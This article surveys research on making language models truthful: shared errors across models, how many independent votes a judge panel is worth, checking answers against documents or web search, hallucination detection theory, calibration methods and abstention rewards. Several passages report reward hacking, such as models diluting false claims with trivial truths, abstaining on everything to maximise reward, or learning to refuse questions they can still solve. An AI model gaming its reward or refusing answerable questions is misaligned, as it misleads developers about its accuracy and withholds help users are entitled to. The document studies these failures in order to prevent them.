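Models that get the same question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. If the average includes questions that only one model missed, it is somewhat inflated, because each of those counts as 100% agreement. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, such as those about a document that the prompt left out.

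Even so, 87% is far above chance. With four options, two wrong models would match by chance one-third of the time, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). That study also found that models agreed more when they had the same developer, a shared architecture or similar size, and that more accurate models agreed more on their errors.

Models can agree for reasons other than shared falsehoods. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models made the same choice more often than chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35. The researchers attribute this to biases in the models rather than shared knowledge. A letter in the string might prompt the same choice from several models, but that would do little to explain why they share factual errors.

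Much of the difference between studies comes from the form of the answers:

| Source | Form of answer | Measure of shared error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tan and colleagues | Short free text | Consistent errors that a second model also makes consistently | 5–29% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, MATH | Mathematical answer | Questions with several wrong models on which they converge on one error | 53% |
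| Manrique and colleagues | Four options | Wrong models that choose the same wrong option | 87% |

With only two options, the figure would be 100%, because there is only one way to be wrong. Yes-or-no questions are therefore the least favourable setting for exposing a falsehood, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable for voting. The form of the answer explains only part of the gap between the rows, because they also measure different things. Tan and colleagues include questions that the second model answers correctly, while the other two rows cover only models that are already wrong.

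### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Correlated errors reduce the evidence in a vote. If n judges are equally reliable and each pair has an error correlation of r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r) times as large as it would be with independent errors. The panel therefore carries as much information about that average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to language models that judge which of two responses is better. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, and an average correlation of 0.21. That gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

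Three frontier judges from different providers (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as only 1.4. But fewer effective votes did not mean worse decisions, as results on the same 400 pairs of responses show:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
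| Three frontier judges | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The formula measures how much votes duplicate one another, not how accurate they are. A judge that flips a coin makes errors uncorrelated with everyone else's, but it adds nothing to the decision. When Hossain and colleagues altered the labels to simulate a group of judges failing together, the number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even as the majority became less reliable.

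For a second opinion, it is more useful to know how often one judge is wrong when another is. If both have an error rate of q, this is

q + r(1 − q).

With q at 8% and r at 0.56, a second frontier judge would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors and contradict about 40%. If their errors were independent, it would contradict 92%.

Using a model from a different company may not help much more than using another model from the same company. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. In Ning Liu's mathematics and science tests, the correlation fell from 0.68 between samples of one model to 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families, so most of the drop came from using a different model, even one in the same family.

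Correlations also depend on what counts as an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. But forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 70% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens. The 0.77 may therefore reflect shared uncertainty about the future as well as shared false beliefs.

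### Choosing an answer or raising a doubt

Most of the negative results are about whether a vote picks the right answer. Abstention training needs only a sign that the model's own answer may be wrong, which is easier to get. In the Colombian law results, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on most of Gemini's errors some other model gave the correct answer.

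If Gemini had declined every question on which any other model disagreed with it, it would have avoided at least 24 of its 29 errors, because all 15 models failed on only five questions. But it would also have declined 181 of its 276 correct answers, because all the models were right on only 95 questions. With a smaller panel of strong models, it would decline fewer correct answers but miss more errors.

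In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a model gave 500 unanimous right answers and 60 unanimous wrong ones, for an accuracy of 89% on those 560 questions. Suppose a second model disagrees with 10% of the right answers and repeats 20% of the wrong ones. If the first model declines to answer whenever the two disagree, 450 right answers and 12 wrong ones remain, and accuracy on answered questions rises to 97%. If the second model repeats 60% of the wrong answers instead, 36 of them remain and accuracy is 93%. A developer can estimate how often the second model disputes right answers and repeats wrong ones by testing it on a few hundred questions with known answers before using it to set training targets.

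*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* also rejects agreement among models as proof, but suggests that it may help identify questions that need a search, a tool or a person. Disagreement is a more reliable signal than agreement, because at least one of two conflicting answers to a clear factual question must be wrong.

How much a second model helps also depends on where the falsehood came from. The aluminum error may be hard to catch this way, because Tan and colleagues found blogs and informal articles that call aluminum the lightest structural metal, and other models have probably learned from the same kind of text. Similarly, Liu found that when all four models on a panel made the same error on GPQA, they had all applied the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the textbook's default unit when the question called for another. A fifth model that had learned the same convention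 would only make the wrong answer look better supported.

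## Checking answers against outside evidence

A table of densities lists magnesium as lighter than aluminum, so it can expose the aluminum error no matter how many models share it. Evidence like this provides ground truth, a judgement of correctness from outside the model being trained. Sources of ground truth differ in what they can check, how much they cost and how they go wrong.

| Source | What it can check | Main cost | Typical mistakes |
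| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human or expert labels | Almost any answer that a person can judge or look up | Skilled time for every answer | Misconceptions the labellers share, errors that are hard to spot |
| Reference documents | Claims the documents cover | Collecting the documents and matching them to answers | Outdated or mistaken passages |
| Web search | Most published facts | A search for each question, and a model to read the pages | Popular errors, irrelevant pages, misreadings |
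| Code execution | Calculations and programs | Writing the tests | Bugs that the tests miss |
| Proof checkers | Formal derivations | Translating the question into formal language | A formal statement that differs from the original question |
| Later events | Predictions | Waiting | Unclear outcomes |

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) points out that a failed code test proves a program is wrong, but passing tests do not prove it is right. If a model is rewarded for the verdict "correct" whenever no test fails, it will also be rewarded for giving that verdict on programs whose bugs the tests miss. In the paper's logic puzzles, by contrast, a checker can confirm either verdict. The model shows that a statement follows from the rules by giving the chain of steps, or that it does not follow by listing everything that does.

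Documents can support a claim, contradict it or not mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore sorts claims into supported, refuted and insufficient. A checker without the third category has to count unmentioned claims as true or false. *LLMpedia* takes its evidence from selected websites instead of a general web search.

People also find some errors much harder to spot than others. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 2,728 examples about images and separated the errors that people readily notice from those they tend to miss. They trained three models with larger penalties for errors on questions that people check less accurately. Accuracy on the hard-to-spot group was 5.8 to 9.7 points higher than with a reward for accuracy alone. But this penalty still requires someone to have established the right answer.

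### Llama 3 and its source texts

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used reference documents to train refusals, through a procedure called knowledge probing. The developers took passages from the pretraining text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. They sampled several answers from the model, then had it judge, with the passage as reference, whether each answer was correct and whether it was informative. If the answers were consistently informative but incorrect, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became training data.

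Checking against a passage reverses how agreement-based training treats the aluminum answer. If the model answers "aluminum" ten times and the passage names magnesium, the result is a refusal. The procedure writes that refusal, so the model does not have to produce one itself when it answers the question.

The check is reliable only if the passage is accurate. If the passage came from one of the blogs that call aluminum the lightest structural metal, the judge would pass all ten answers. Meta's paper acknowledges that pretraining text is not always correct, and Meta also collected a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

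### Rewarding answers that survive a web search

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used web pages to check answers during reinforcement learning. For each training prompt, they saved up to ten pages from Google Search. When the model wrote a response, a program selected the eight most relevant chunks of text, and Qwen3-32B looked for contradictions between the response and those chunks. The reward was 1 if it found none and 0 if it found any.

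The share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% before training to 37.5% after. Its biographies became shorter, averaging 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). On short questions, the model learned to abstain. The figures for correct answers and for questions declined before training are derived from the paper's other results.

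| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

These are large reductions in error for a small loss of correct answers. Chen and colleagues did not report how many of the remaining errors were consistent, and the algorithm is weak on questions that the model consistently gets wrong. As with FiSCoRe, samples have no direct effect on the model when they all get the same reward. If every sample is "aluminum" and the pages contradict it, they all get 0. Training on other questions may make the model more likely to abstain in general, and once one sample is "I don't know", that sample gets 1 and the algorithm can reinforce it.

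The reward is also 1 for every "I don't know", the same as for a correct answer, so a model that abstained on everything would get the maximum reward. The main safeguard against this is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative replies.

A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are true can exploit the reward in a different way. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, warns that a model can dilute its errors with trivial truths. If two of a reply's ten claims are false, adding ten trivial truths cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%. Chen and colleagues trained one model on a claim-based score and found that its replies became more superficial. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, while training with the all-or-nothing reward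 gave 53.9%.

Checking every response during training is expensive, even with saved pages. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses search only to create labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, marks the factual claims in a set of responses as supported or false, and the researchers train probes on the original model's activations to predict those marks. The probes then supply the reward, which saves searches, but a probe may again miss a falsehood that the model represents as true.

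### Why a detector needs labelled errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without further assumptions, giving a detector a large collection of true statements but no labelled errors usually fails.

Karbasi and colleagues treat a possible world as the set of statements true in it. The detector is given a collection of possible worlds but isn't told which one is actual. It receives true statements one at a time, in an order that eventually includes all of them, and it can test whether the language model would output any given statement. After each true statement, it guesses whether the model ever outputs a falsehood. It succeeds if its guesses eventually become right and stay right. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can do this exactly when the true statements alone would eventually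 identify the actual world. A 1980 result by Dana Angluin implies that few collections of worlds allow that.

The difficulty appears in a small example where the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one additional world, all of them are true. The language model outputs every statement, so it makes errors in every world except that additional one.

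1. Show the detector statement 1 over and over. This fits world 1, so the detector must eventually report errors.
2. Now show it statement 2 over and over. This fits world 2, so it must again report errors.
3. Continue with statement 3 and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so the actual world is the one where everything is true and the model makes no errors. But the detector has reported errors infinitely often, so it never settles on the right verdict.

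(The paper's own example does not work. In it, world i contains the multiples of i, but the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals i, which identifies the world.)

The task is always possible when the detector receives every statement, labelled true or false. It reports an error once it reaches a false statement that the model would output. In world n, this happens at statement n + 1 at the latest.

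An ordinary answer key often contains the labelled errors already, because when a question has only one right answer, marking "magnesium" as correct also marks "aluminum" as wrong. The theorem's negative result applies where a true answer does not rule out false ones in this way. Its positive result has limited practical use because it assumes perfect labels that eventually cover every statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it could work with faulty ones.

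### What 1,000 labels can correct

Experiments suggest that a detector can learn a lot from few labels if it has first learned from agreement. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) introduces a two-stage method called EliCal, which adds a small trainable component to a frozen model. The component reads a question and predicts a confidence score before the model answers. In the first stage, it learns to predict agreement, the share of 20 samples that match the model's answer at temperature 0. This stage uses about 568,000 questions and no answer key. In the second stage, it learns to predict the share of samples that are correct, using only 1,000 labeled questions.

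The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. 2WikiMultihopQA contains questions that require combining several facts.

| | Agreement among 20 samples | First stage only | 1,000 labels only | Both stages, 1,000 labels | Both stages, all labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ParaRel | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
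| Average of five sets | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With 1,000 labels, EliCal's average AUROC is about 98% of what training on all the labels achieves. Because guessing scores 0.5, a stricter comparison uses only the improvement over guessing, and by that measure EliCal reaches about 95%.

The labels must have taught the model which questions deserved less confidence, rather than just lowering its confidence overall. On 2WikiMultihopQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.82. Lowering every score by 20 points would have left AUROC unchanged, because the order of the questions would have stayed the same.

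It probably learned about kinds of questions rather than particular misconceptions. A random 1,000 labels would include about 295 from 2WikiMultihopQA and 236 from ParaRel, whose questions follow fixed templates. Those are enough to learn that a model tends to fail on one template, or on questions that need two facts, even when its samples agree. But a label for a misconception about metals is little help in detecting one about the moon. The confidence score also depends only on the question, so it cannot take into account anything suspicious about the answer "aluminum".

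The TriviaQA results support this reading, but only weakly, because a small group of consistent falsehoods barely changes AUROC. TriviaQA's questions are varied, and the labels added little. AUROC rose from 0.86 after the first stage to 0.88 with 1,000 labels and 0.89 with all of them, still slightly below the score for sampling 20 answers. The published dataset includes 20 marked samples per question, so researchers could test this directly by comparing EliCal's scores for unanimous right answers and unanimous wrong answers.

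### Training agreement to mean something

Labels can also change the samples themselves, so that wrong answers stop agreeing. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* does this with a method called CSR. The model answers a question eight times. For each answer, let Q be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let a be the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. The reward is

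Q + λ[Qa + (1 − Q)(1 − a)].

The first term rewards correctness. The part in brackets rewards a correct answer for agreeing with the others and a wrong one for disagreeing with them. The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

If five answers are "aluminum" and three are "magnesium", and λ is 1, each "aluminum" earns 3/7, or 0.43, and each "magnesium" earns 1 + 2/7, or 1.29. Majority-vote training would instead reward "aluminum" and penalise "magnesium". If seven answers are "aluminum" and one is "titanium", "titanium" earns 1 and each "aluminum" earns 0.14. Training then makes a different wrong answer more likely. This still helps, because the model's wrong answers become less consistent, and an agreement score can catch inconsistent errors.

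Late in training, when λ is 1.2, a lone wrong answer earns more (1.2) than a lone correct one (1). If all eight answers are "aluminum", they all earn 0, so CSR has the same problem as the search-based reward.

The researchers trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets. They compared these models with the original models and with models trained on the correctness reward alone. They estimated confidence from semantic entropy.

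| | AUROC: original | AUROC: correctness only | AUROC: CSR | Calibration error: original | Calibration error: correctness only | Calibration error: CSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 17.3% | 18.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 25.9% | 25.8% | 11.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 20.1% | 20.6% | 13.0% |

The improvement was largest among the most confident answers, where it matters most for abstention. On TriviaQA, a threshold that accepted 10% of the Qwen model's wrong answers also accepted about 70% of its right ones, compared with less than 40% for every other method tested. Both parts of the reward were necessary. Without the correctness term, the Llama model's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3%, because the model could then earn a high score by giving eight different wrong answers.

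A developer could apply CSR first and then train the model to abstain when its answers disagree. The labels would make agreement more trustworthy on unlabeled questions. No published experiment seems to have tried this.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Another approach includes abstention directly in the reward. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, where λ is now the size of the penalty. This applies the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues to training. An answer with probability q of being correct earns q − λ(1 − q) points on average, so answering scores better on average than abstaining when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ), the break-even confidence. This is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. An answer key determines the reward, so q is the answer's real chance of being correct, which is zero for "aluminum" however often the model repeats that answer.

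In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a penalty of 1. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no documents to consult, its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average, while its correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. A version that treated abstentions as errors raised correct answers to 36.7%, but it almost never abstained and answered 63.3% of the questions wrongly.

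They also changed the reward for abstaining. With a reward of u, answering pays when 2q − 1 is greater than u, so the break-even confidence is (1 + u)/2. These are the Llama model's results on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
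| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The original Llama model gave many wrong answers at every level of confidence, and the training substantially reduced the overconfident ones. On a set of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, the trained model declined to answer 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong. Neither result separates errors the model repeats consistently from errors that vary between attempts. However, unlike agreement-based training, this method never rewards a falsehood that the answer key marks as wrong.

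### When abstention rewards fail

Studies from the second half of 2026 found that a sound reward can still produce the wrong behaviour. For example, the usual training algorithm can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this to the step that divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. If six of ten samples abstain and four are wrong, a penalty of 1 gives the abstentions a score of +0.82 and the errors −1.22. A penalty of 9 gives the same scores, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty. The size matters only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

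This explains why an earlier attempt to make one model follow different confidence targets failed. He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation and scaled down the very large penalties that came with high targets. When they raised the target in the prompt from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

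A model can also learn to refuse every question if answering them all would lose points on average, as *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows. Training then pushes the model to abstain more, even on questions it can answer, because the decision to abstain is partly shared across questions. If the model answers with probability s, the reward's effect on that decision is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The penalty for drifting from the original model weakens by the same factor, so it does little to get the model answering again.

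The failure is hard to see in the training curve because average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points. In experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took less than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another error once answers become rare. A penalty of 4.5 should make the break-even confidence 82%, but the training then behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the break-even confidence 50%.

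Bottman and Oblomkov studied the balance between the rewards for correct answers and for abstentions. If these rewards are r and b, and the model is right with probability p, it should keep answering through training when pr is greater than b. They tested this on grade-school mathematics with a small Qwen model whose answers were right 70% of the time before training. No run in which pr exceeded b ended with the model abstaining on nearly everything. The model can also keep answering when pr starts slightly below b, if it becomes more accurate before it stops trying. The search-based reward is 1 for either a correct answer or an abstention, so pr can never exceed b, which may be why this reward depended so heavily on the drift penalty.

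Che and colleagues propose making the model always answer and report a confidence c. It earns a reward for correctness plus

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The system abstains only later, when it shows answers to users, by applying a threshold to c. In their experiments this raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. It also suits consistent falsehoods. If every sample says "aluminum" but one reports 95% confidence and another 20%, the second part of the reward is 0.10 for the first and 0.96 for the second. Training can therefore lower the model's confidence in the answer even though the answer itself never varies.

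### When the ground truth is wrong

All these methods inherit the mistakes in their answer keys, and even SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain mistakes. Answer keys also go out of date. If a key still names a former record holder, training penalises a model for naming the current one.

Random mistakes in the answer key make some of a model's right answers look wrong, and the model may learn not to give them, but these mistakes would rarely match one of its consistent falsehoods. If the key came from sources that repeat popular errors, it might confirm some of those falsehoods, and the training would then reward them and penalise the correct answers if the model ever gave them.

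Web search is especially vulnerable to this because models learn from much of the same text that search engines index. Ten pages that call aluminum the lightest structural metal may all have copied one another and so provide little more evidence than one page. The search query can also bias the results. Chen and colleagues searched with what they call the ground-truth response to each prompt, which was apparently a chatbot's reply, since the prompts came from a collection of conversations with OpenAI models. If the reply named aluminum, the search would tend to find pages that agree with it.

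Using several judges does not remove the reliance on reference answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues had three models mark the trained Llama model's answers on CRAG, and the measured error rate ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%. The result therefore does not depend on one judge, but all three compared the answers with the same references.

Sources closer to the original measurement or record are less likely to repeat a misconception. A table of densities is better evidence about aluminum than an article on lightweight metals, because whoever compiled the table measured each metal without needing an opinion on which is lightest. The answer key also needs a definition of "structural metal", because the table doesn't show that lithium, which is lighter than magnesium, is too soft to build with.
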